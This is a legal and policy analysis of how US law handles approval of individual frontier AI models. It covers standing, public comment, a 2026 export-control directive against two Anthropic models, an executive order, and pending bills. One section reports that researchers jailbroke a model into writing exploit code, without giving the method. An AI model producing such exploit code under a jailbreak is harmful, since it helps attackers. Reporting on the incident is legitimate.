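### Two rulings from June 2025

Even a person with a real injury needs a statute that lets them sue. The APA gives that right to a "person" adversely affected by agency action, but statutes for particular licenses can be narrower.

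The Supreme Court's *NRC v. Texas* (2025) concerned a 40-year license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. A Texas state agency and Fasken, a company with oil wells and cattle in the area, commented on the NRC's draft environmental study. Fasken also asked to intervene in the licensing proceeding, which Texas never did, but the NRC refused and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. Texas and Fasken both sued over the license in the Fifth Circuit, which canceled it.

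The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6-3. Under the Hobbs Act, only a "party aggrieved" can challenge an NRC license in court. Kavanaugh, now writing for the Supreme Court, reasoned that Congress had used "person" in the APA four years earlier and must have meant something narrower by "party". Under the Atomic Energy Act, an outsider becomes a party only when the NRC admits it to the proceeding. The Court compared commenting to filing a friend-of-the-court brief, which doesn't entitle the filer to appeal. It left a small exception for agency actions that violate a specific prohibition in a statute, but said such claims rarely succeed.

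Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought that taking an active part in the licensing process was enough. He noted that the NRC had devoted 173 pages of its environmental study to summarizing and answering comments, including those from Texas and Fasken. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. State of Texas* (2025), a brief supporting the challengers, quoted a Fifth Circuit judge's complaint that the NRC "controls the courthouse door" by choosing who may be a party. The majority answered that anyone the NRC turns away can ask a court to review that refusal, as Fasken had done. That is a fair answer for a group with lawyers who watch the Federal Register, but it doesn't help someone who learns about a license after the deadline to intervene.

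Two days later, the Supreme Court read another statute more generously in *FDA v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025). The FDA had refused to let Reynolds keep selling its Vuse Alto e-cigarettes. Reynolds is based in North Carolina, but it sued in the Fifth Circuit together with a Houston vape shop and a Mississippi association of gas stations and convenience stores. The FDA argued that only the company that applied could sue.

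The Court held by seven votes to two that the retailers could sue as well, because the tobacco statute lets "any person adversely affected" challenge a denial. Justice Barrett applied the "zone of interests" test, which she called "not especially demanding". A challenger passes if the statute at least arguably protects or regulates its interest. The retailers passed because the denial cost them sales, and they risked prison if they sold the product anyway. Barrett also noted that the statute lets only the "holder" of an application sue when the FDA withdraws an approval, so Congress knew how to write a narrower clause. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) summarizes Justice Jackson's dissent, which Justice Sotomayor joined, as arguing that Congress meant to protect manufacturers, since the application process is between them and the FDA.

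If the AI statute copied the tobacco law's wording, an AI developer could choose a court in the same way. A California developer, for example, could sue alongside a Texas company that had planned to resell the model. The government called the e-cigarette makers' use of this tactic "remarkable" forum shopping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Side With E-Cigarette Makers in FDA Venue Dispute* (2025). The ruling is less useful to opponents of a product, because the clause covers denials. Anyone challenging an e-cigarette's approval would have to rely on the APA.

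### Five people sue over the assistant

Suppose the agency approves the general-purpose assistant, and five challengers ask a court to set the approval aside. The example statute has no review clause, so they sue under the APA.

A worried citizen who has read about the three biosecurity tasks the model solved and thinks the agency was reckless has no standing to sue. Everyone else shares her fear, and her personal risk is tiny by the agency's own figures. Writing to the agency before the decision would not give her standing.

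After the mifepristone case, a safety nonprofit that spent $200,000 analyzing the approval and warning the public would not gain standing from that spending. It could still sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them has standing. A member such as a hospital network or software company that could show a specific threat from the model would help more than 100,000 worried individuals. In a separate opinion in the mifepristone case, which no other justice joined, Justice Thomas doubted that groups should be able to sue for their members' injuries at all.

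The nonprofit would have another way to sue if the statute required the agency to publish the safety case. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that voters could sue over information that a statute entitled them to see. The medical associations had not claimed this kind of injury. If the agency withheld a required evaluation report, the nonprofit could probably sue to get it, as long as it could show how it would use the report. The court might order only the report's release, or it might also set the approval aside, as the D.C. Circuit did with the permit in *Gerber*.

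**A rival developer** that sells a competing assistant and will lose customers has standing, because that loss is a recognized injury. It is less clear whether a law about dangerous models protects the rival's interest in market share. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA* (1988), the D.C. Circuit turned away companies that sold advanced waste treatment and wanted stricter rules, because their aim was to sell more treatment. But in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers* (1940), the Supreme Court let a radio station challenge a competitor's license, even though the FCC didn't have to consider the station's lost income. The Court suggested that Congress may have wanted someone with a financial motive to point out the agency's legal errors. The Reynolds decision also favors the rival, whose suit could probably go ahead if the AI statute let any "adversely affected" person sue.

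**A firm hacked by the model** is the only one of the five that the model has already harmed. Suppose criminals used the assistant to break into the firm's network and steal customer records. The government would argue that the criminals caused the injury, not the approval. The firm could reply that courts can trace an injury to a government decision even through other people's unlawful conduct, if that conduct was predictable. The Supreme Court did so in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about people failing to answer the census. A passage in the safety case predicting such attacks would greatly strengthen the firm's argument.

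The firm's bigger problem is the remedy. Setting the approval aside wouldn't recover the records, and section 702 of the APA doesn't allow money damages. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not get an order against future chokeholds without showing that he was likely to be choked again. So the firm needs evidence of continuing attacks. It would at least have time to collect that evidence, because under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the usual six-year limit for suing under the APA starts when the decision injures the person suing, which may be years after the approval. A review clause like the Hobbs Act's would instead set a deadline of 60 days after the decision, which might pass before the hack happened.

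**A state** could sue on the same terms as the firm if attackers had used the model against the state's own computer systems. It would also have a good claim if the approval overrode its own AI law. It couldn't sue just to protect its residents from the federal government. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court gave states "special solicitude" when it let Massachusetts sue over climate change, but in *United States v. Texas* (2023) it warned that indirect effects on a state's budget can be too remote to support a suit. The cost of preparing hospitals for a possible attack seems too remote.

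Some lower courts apply these limits less strictly than others. In January 2025 the Fifth Circuit declined to extend the mifepristone ruling to a suit by Texas over immigration policy. The Supreme Court had denied three other states' request to join the mifepristone case, according to the docket in Justia's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

### What a right to comment would add

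If the example statute required comment, the biologist who found a flaw in the tests could put an objection in the record before the decision. The agency would have to answer the objection if it was significant, and a judge could read both. This would matter most to challengers who already had standing, such as the rival or the hacked firm, because they could rely on objections that other people had filed.

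If the agency ignored the requirement and took no comments, people with a concrete interest at stake would find it easier to sue. The Supreme Court explained in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that someone living beside the site of a proposed dam can challenge a missing environmental study without proving that the study would have stopped the dam. Similarly, the hacked firm wouldn't have to prove that public comments would have changed the agency's decision. This wouldn't help the worried citizen, because *Summers* still requires an injury besides the lost chance to comment.

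Commenting might also make someone a party. In *NRC v. Texas*, the Court said that something less than formal intervention may be enough in rulemakings, and "perhaps" in some less formal adjudications. If Congress put AI approvals under the Hobbs Act but provided for written comments instead of a hearing, commenters would have a decent argument that they were parties. Congress could settle the matter by letting "any person who commented and is adversely affected" seek review. It couldn't let every commenter sue, because the Constitution requires an injury.

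### What winning would achieve

A court that finds an approval unlawful normally sets it aside and returns the application to the agency. The developer would then have to stop offering the model until the agency made a new decision. The D.C. Circuit sometimes leaves a decision in force while the agency corrects it, depending on how serious the mistake is and how much disruption canceling the decision would cause. It might do this if the agency forgot to explain one test result, especially if hospitals already depended on the model. A court wouldn't usually write its own conditions for release or order the agency to refuse the model.

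Nobody can retrieve model weights once they are published, so an opponent would need a stay under section 705 before the release. But the developer might publish the weights within an hour of getting approval. Congress could give opponents time to seek a stay by making approvals of weight releases take effect after, say, 14 days.

A developer whose application the agency refuses has few of these problems. It is clearly injured, learns of the decision at once, and knows the whole safety case because it wrote it. The Reynolds decision suggests that the developer's resellers could also sue if Congress used similar wording. The developer may still lose, since judges would defer to the agency's technical judgement. If it wins, the agency can often refuse again with better reasons.

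Even so, an agency that expects a lawsuit only when it refuses a model has a reason to approve in close cases. It will also tend to explain its refusals more carefully than its approvals. Congress can't remove this imbalance by giving everyone standing, because the Constitution limits who can sue in federal court. Those limits don't apply to agencies, so Congress could let anyone who commented appeal to an independent panel inside the agency, as the EPA does for water permits. The worried citizen could then get a second decision on her objection, though she still couldn't take it to court if the panel disagreed.

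## How does the US government decide about individual models now?

The US government mostly decides about individual models through voluntary testing and private talks with developers. In June 2026 it also used an export control order against two Anthropic models. The public had no enforceable right to comment on any of this. Export control law exempts such orders from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, and a voluntary test probably isn't an agency action that anyone could challenge.

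### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, wherever located.

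That covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

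Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Sexton notes that the government never explained its decision, so most of what the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic.

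On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the license requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter and promised the government earlier access to future models. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

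So for 18 days Anthropic needed an approval in the strict sense, at least to serve foreigners. The process resembled a safety case review, because Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough and government researchers tested them. But nobody outside the process knew what standard the safeguards had to meet.

### The law behind it

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), written before the letter was public, inferred that Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That was right. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), he cited two provisions:

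- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a license because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.

Lawyers disagree about whether these provisions authorized the directive. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer abroad uses a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had earlier advised cloud companies that renting out computing power is a service its rules don't cover. The directive ended before a court settled either question.

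Section 4821, the most important provision for public comment, exempts functions under the export control statute from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5. That removes notice-and-comment, the duty to explain a denial, the protections for license holders and ordinary court review. Section 552, which contains the Freedom of Information Act, still applies, but the export statute keeps license applications confidential unless Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Commerce must still offer a formal hearing before it fines a company, so Anthropic could have had a trial-type hearing about a fine for disobeying the letter, but not about the letter itself.

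The export statute has one comment requirement. Section 4817 lets Commerce control emerging technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, and that process must "include a notice and comment period". On June 18, Rep. Liccardo's office asked Commerce whether it had followed this process (*Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). (The letter cites subsection (b)(2)(B), but the comment period is in subsection (a)(2)(C).) Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

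His answer makes more sense if the order was based on section 744.22, which doesn't depend on that process. Commerce could also point out that in 2018 it asked for comments on controlling AI technology, though nobody could have commented on a model like Fable 5 at the time.

Even if Commerce skipped a required step, it would be difficult to win a court challenge over it. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese yarn maker challenged export restrictions that Commerce had imposed over alleged forced labor. Because the statute rules out APA review, the company had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers, and the D.C. Circuit thought the company was unlikely to succeed.

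Anthropic might have done better with a constitutional claim. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the President ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a due process right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The government would reply that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreign countries, but that argument is weaker when the customers live in California. A due process claim by the company would not help a member of the public.

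Without section 4821, the government would have had to rely on the APA's own exceptions for military and foreign affairs functions, which don't prevent court review and depend on what the agency is doing. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have a good claim to the exception if it set a test for cyberweapons, but a civilian agency licensing a chatbot would not, even if foreigners might misuse the chatbot. In *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* (2020), the Ninth Circuit refused to let the government skip comment on an asylum rule just because immigration touches on foreign relations, and required it to show that taking comment would have "definitely undesirable international consequences".

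### The executive order

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order that suggested a lighter approach. Section 3 of that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense. The NSA's director uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The section also sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners.

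An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because companies could run the government's review alongside their other preparations for release. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so scoring badly on biosecurity tasks would not make a model "covered".

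Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This stops officials from using section 3 to require licenses, but it doesn't stop them from using other powers. The June directive therefore didn't violate section 3(c), even though Anthropic ended up needing a license.

The order makes the benchmark classified but doesn't require the voluntary framework to be secret. The White House finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on September 10. Someone could request it under the Freedom of Information Act from the Treasury or another agency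 that helped write it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. The first proposal would bring in outside experts without declassifying the tests, but it wouldn't allow for public input.

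### When does a voluntary test become an approval?

The APA lets people challenge "agency action", which includes rules, orders, licenses, sanctions and their equivalents. A report on a voluntary test is probably none of these. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (2002), tobacco companies sued over an EPA report that classified secondhand smoke as a carcinogen. They complained that it encouraged smoking bans, but the Fourth Circuit held that it couldn't review the report because the report had no direct legal effect. Designating a model as "covered" seems similarly unreviewable, as long as the developer can ignore the designation.

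But a program may need public comment even if the agency calls it voluntary. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), the federal workplace safety agency planned to inspect about 12,500 of the country's more dangerous worksites. It offered to cut an employer's chance of inspection by 70 to 90 percent if the employer adopted a safety program that went beyond what the law required. Employers could decline, but the D.C. Circuit still held that the plan was a rule that needed public comment, because the agency was using the threat of inspection to change how employers behaved.

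The AI framework would look much like that plan if officials promised to spare developers from export directives in return for early access to their models. The government could invoke the military exception, since the NSA runs the benchmark. It could also deny making that promise, and outsiders can't check the denial while the framework is secret.

Pressure on a single company is harder to challenge. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. If OpenAI was free to refuse, the delay was a business decision, and a court would have no government action to review. But if officials hinted at an order like the one Anthropic received, the request was in effect a refusal of permission to release the model.

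In free speech cases, courts have examined whether such requests were coercive. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, and police officers followed up. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. A developer could rely on that case if a court accepted that releasing a model is speech. But the developer would have to be willing to sue, and a company that wants the government's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason not to. The APA wouldn't help much against the White House itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Act.

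The practical question is whether a developer could say no to the government and release the model anyway. Anthropic couldn't during the directive, at least for foreign users. The text of Executive Order 14409 allows developers to do so. Whether OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 this way depends on unpublished conversations.

### Other powers the government could use

The memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while President Biden's AI order was still in force, surveys laws that could apply to frontier models. It concludes that existing powers can't support a full licensing system but could support parts of one. It rates new uses of export controls as likely. It adds that these controls generally don't cover openly published software, so the government's strongest current tool would be least effective against an open release of model weights.

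The table lists the other powers that the memo considers most promising, with the procedure that applies to each.

| Power | Possible use | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Require reports on training and tests; in theory, steer scarce chips to developers that meet safety conditions | At least 30 days of comment on regulations, except urgent temporary ones; no comment on individual orders |
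| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict foreign dealings after the President declares an emergency | No comment period |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) consumer protection law | Act against unfair or deceptive conduct, such as false safety claims | Formal hearing for the company; 30 days of public comment on settlements that lead to an FTC order |
| Federal funding and contracts | Make safety testing a condition of receiving money | No APA comment requirement; a separate statute requires comment on major procurement policies |

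Biden's order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President direct industry for national defense. The renewal that the memo describes ran only until September 2025, so any new use depends on whether Congress has extended the act since.

The FTC is the only one of these that regularly asks for public comment on decisions about a single company. But it usually acts after a product is on sale, and it would ask whether the developer misled or unfairly harmed consumers. A developer that openly admitted its model was dangerous might not have misled anyone.

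### Worse than a licensing system?

Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, dislikes the idea of an "FDA for AI" but thinks the current arrangement may be worse, because an FDA-style agency would at least have to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals. He calls the current arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", in which companies that don't submit to voluntary tests will probably face retaliation.

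The Fable 5 case doesn't support that last claim very well, because Anthropic had, by its own account, worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test the safeguards. That cooperation didn't protect the company. There were other reasons to suspect retaliation. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and in early March the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. But the Amazon report also gave officials a security reason, and it's unclear from the evidence which mattered more.

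Sexton draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. He argues that the government already has a veto over releases, so Congress should replace it with mandatory vetting of every frontier model. His version would give defenders of critical infrastructure access first, set time limits on decisions to block a model, and make evaluations "as transparent as practicable". He also wants to raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. He admits that putting this power in the executive branch would let future administrations abuse it.

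Sexton has the stronger argument about equal treatment. If weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, a rule that applied to every developer would either have left Fable 5 unrestricted or restricted the others too. Londoño has a point that mandatory vetting would delay every frontier model, not just those that worry officials. But he also wants Congress to create a process with clear standards and limits on the regulators. Anthropic has asked for a statutory process too. None of the three specifically asks for public comment on individual models, although Londoño wants "scientific critique" of decisions to restrict them.

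## What procedures do US frontier AI laws and bills contain?

No US frontier AI law requires public comment on an individual safety case, and neither does any bill covered here that has a published text. Most don't create an approval process. The FRONTIER Act would let the public comment on the agency's general rules. However, private organizations would assess the developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model without hearing from the public.

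The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. They introduced the bill in July, and Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that by December 1 Trahan was considering moving ahead without him. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

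### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duties increase with the developer's size:

- Every such developer must publish a report on a new model before or at its release, and must report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours.
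- A large developer must also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit and register with the Department of Commerce. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organization. This is a private body, licensed by Commerce, that assesses whether the developer's framework and practices are good enough.

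Registration comes closest to an approval, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only matters such as the company's address, owners and contacts, and the bill doesn't let Commerce reject the statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

### Comment on the rules

Section 3 of the bill requires every regulation to follow section 553 of the APA. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write rules on the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organizations, the minimum requirements for their assessments, and which changes to a model are substantial. The public could comment on all of these rules.

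Section 3 adds little to existing law, since the APA would normally require comment on these rules. Section 553's exceptions also apply, so the Under Secretary could still issue guidance without comment or claim good cause for skipping it. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules, less than the 240 days White House review and public comment could take. Courts have generally refused to treat a statutory deadline as good cause by itself, so the Under Secretary would need a faster White House review or would risk missing the deadline.

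The rules might not specify how much risk is acceptable. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it sets no numerical threshold. The Under Secretary could include a threshold in the minimum requirements for assessments, and the public could then comment on it. Otherwise the verification organizations would have to decide for themselves how to apply the test.

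### Licensing the verifiers

An organization that wants a license must submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the organization assesses meet the bill's risk standard.

This decision concerns one applicant, so it would be an order, for which the APA wouldn't require public comment. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licenses, but it doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish the plans or invite outside views. An organization could therefore write the limit of five biosecurity tasks into its plan without the public hearing about it. Another organization could set the limit at ten, and developers might prefer to hire it. The Under Secretary must revoke an organization's license if models it verified fail the risk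 standard, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That gives the organization a reason not to be too lenient, but only if somebody is likely to find out when a model fails.

If the sponsors wanted to add one comment period to the bill, the assessment plan would be the best place for it. A single plan would govern the assessment of many models, and a comment period on a license application wouldn't delay any particular model's release. The Under Secretary could publish the plan without the test questions.

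Once licensed, the organization must assess the developer at least every six months. Because the organization is private, the APA doesn't require it to seek comment from anyone. The developer doesn't have to wait for an assessment before releasing a model, and the assessment covers the company's practices as a whole, not a safety case for one product. If the organization recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the organization then has seven days to judge whether it is adequate. The bill largely leaves later regulations to determine when a developer must make the changes.

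### What outsiders could read

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular assessment within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets, but the bill has no general exception for confidential commercial information, which FOIA would protect. The developer would therefore have to publish an embarrassing test result, even if it had always kept such results private, unless another exception applied. The exception for a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" could cover a great deal.

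The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general can start a review of a redaction that looks too broad. A researcher could only ask one of them to do so.

The bill also exempts assessment reports and supporting materials held by the government from FOIA. Newer statutes must specifically cite FOIA's Exemption 3 to do this, and the clause doesn't, which may be a drafting flaw. A court would probably enforce the clause anyway, because its meaning is plain and an earlier Congress can't bind a later one, but the sponsors could easily add the citation.

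Suppose a very large developer releases the general-purpose assistant on March 1 and publishes its model report the same day. The report shows that the model solved three of the 100 biosecurity tasks. A biologist who thinks the tasks were too easy can write to the developer, because the report must include a way to contact it. Commerce must also accept safety incident reports from the public, but an easy test isn't an incident, and the agency has to review only developers' reports. She might have to wait until the end of September to read the next regular assessment. She could petition Commerce for stricter assessment rules, which might improve the testing of later models.

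### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The process would work like this:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
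2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days.
3. If the Secretary finds that the risk is real and imminent, a final order can follow while the provisional one is still in force. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

If both sides used all their time, the hearing decision would come on day 40, and the Secretary would have five days to issue the final order before the provisional one lapsed.

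The developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the government has the burden of proof. Because the bill doesn't require a decision "on the record" and allows a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary to preside, a court would probably treat the hearing as informal. The bill gives outsiders no role in the hearing. The Secretary must publish final orders, but only has to send provisional ones to the developer and Congress. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days without telling the public why.

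The developer can apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must decide within 14 days. For a suspended model, this decision is an approval in the strict sense, and the developer would probably support its application with something like a safety case. It is the only such approval in the bill, and it requires no public comment. The Secretary must publish a decision to lift the order but needn't publish a refusal. A normal comment period wouldn't fit into 14 days, but Congress could invite comments as soon as the Secretary published a final order, which would allow up to 90 days for comments without delaying anything.

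Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could review emergency orders, and generally only after the Secretary had issued a final order. It would apply the usual test of whether the order was arbitrary or capricious. The bill doesn't limit suits to the developer, so a customer who lost access to the model might also be able to sue. Suing to make the Secretary suspend a model would be much harder, because the bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order and courts rarely review a refusal to act.

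Section 8 would also be the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might rule out some orders like the June directive.

### Other federal proposals

The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 looks more like an approval regime than the FRONTIER Act does. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing program and give the department the materials it requests, which may include the model's weights. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

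But the developer only has to take part. The department tests the model and gives the developer a report, and no provision stops the developer from releasing a model that did badly. The bill doesn't specify when a developer has finished taking part, so the department could perhaps delay a release by asking for more tests. The developer would then have to argue in court, under the APA, that it had already complied.

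The bill has no public comment provision, and both the testing and the outside assessments meant to "maintain transparency and reliability" are classified. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, so the bill could lead to an approval regime later. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the latest action as the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

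Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that a different group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. By September 14, 2026, the senators hadn't published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. If developers had to wait for the government's answer, the power to block would work like an approval requirement, even if the government approved most models by staying silent.

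Politico reported in October on Anthropic's own draft bill. Under the draft, Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt a model that posed an imminent risk on roughly the scale the FRONTIER Act requires, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

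A court case could be more open than an order from the Secretary. Court filings and hearings are normally public unless the judge seals them, and outsiders can ask to file a friend-of-the-court brief. But the judge would probably seal the most dangerous evidence. The case would also come only after the evaluators or the government had become alarmed, so people who thought an ordinary release was too risky would have no hearing at which to object.

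In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would include safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers. Maloy says companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release, but the announcement doesn't mention approval of individual models or public comment on them. The sponsors are asking for feedback on the outline itself.

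Representative Jayapal's framework for federal AI charters would require approval and is modelled on banking. An applicant who wants to open a national bank publishes a notice, and the public usually has 30 days to comment. If Congress copied that procedure, the public could comment on an AI company's charter application, but not necessarily on each of its models.

Any approval regime would also need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the Democrats' new majorities are too small to reach two-thirds alone. In March the White House opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

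### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no approval step. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which takes reports from the public as well. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and only the attorney general can seek penalties for violating these duties. Much of the FRONTIER Act's transparency section follows the same pattern.

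New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but adds registration and an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped that ban. The ban would not have required approval, because each developer would have judged its own model before release.

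Illinois's SB 315 is the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The auditors are private, as they would be under the FRONTIER Act.

California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have released a model without a certificate, but having one would have helped them defend themselves in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would have published information about them and accepted complaints from the public. Neither bill provided for public comment on the assessment of an individual model.

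### When California requires comment and federal law doesn't

The federal APA applies only to federal agencies, so if a state created an approval regime, that state's administrative procedure act would govern. In California, New York and Illinois, those acts generally require public comment on rules that apply to everyone, but they don't require it on a license for one applicant. A developer might get a hearing if another law required one.

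Section 11340.5 of California's Government Code forbids state agencies to use a guideline, manual or other standard of general application that counts as a regulation unless they have adopted it through the formal procedure. Lawyers call standards that break this ban "underground regulations". A regulation includes any general standard that implements or interprets the law the agency administers. Unlike the federal APA, California law has no broad exceptions for interpretive rules and policy statements.

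In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court voided a state labor agency's written policy on when overtime rules covered workers on boats off the California coast, because the agency had never put the policy through notice and comment. The employers gained little, since the court then interpreted the overtime rules itself and held that they could cover the workers anyway.

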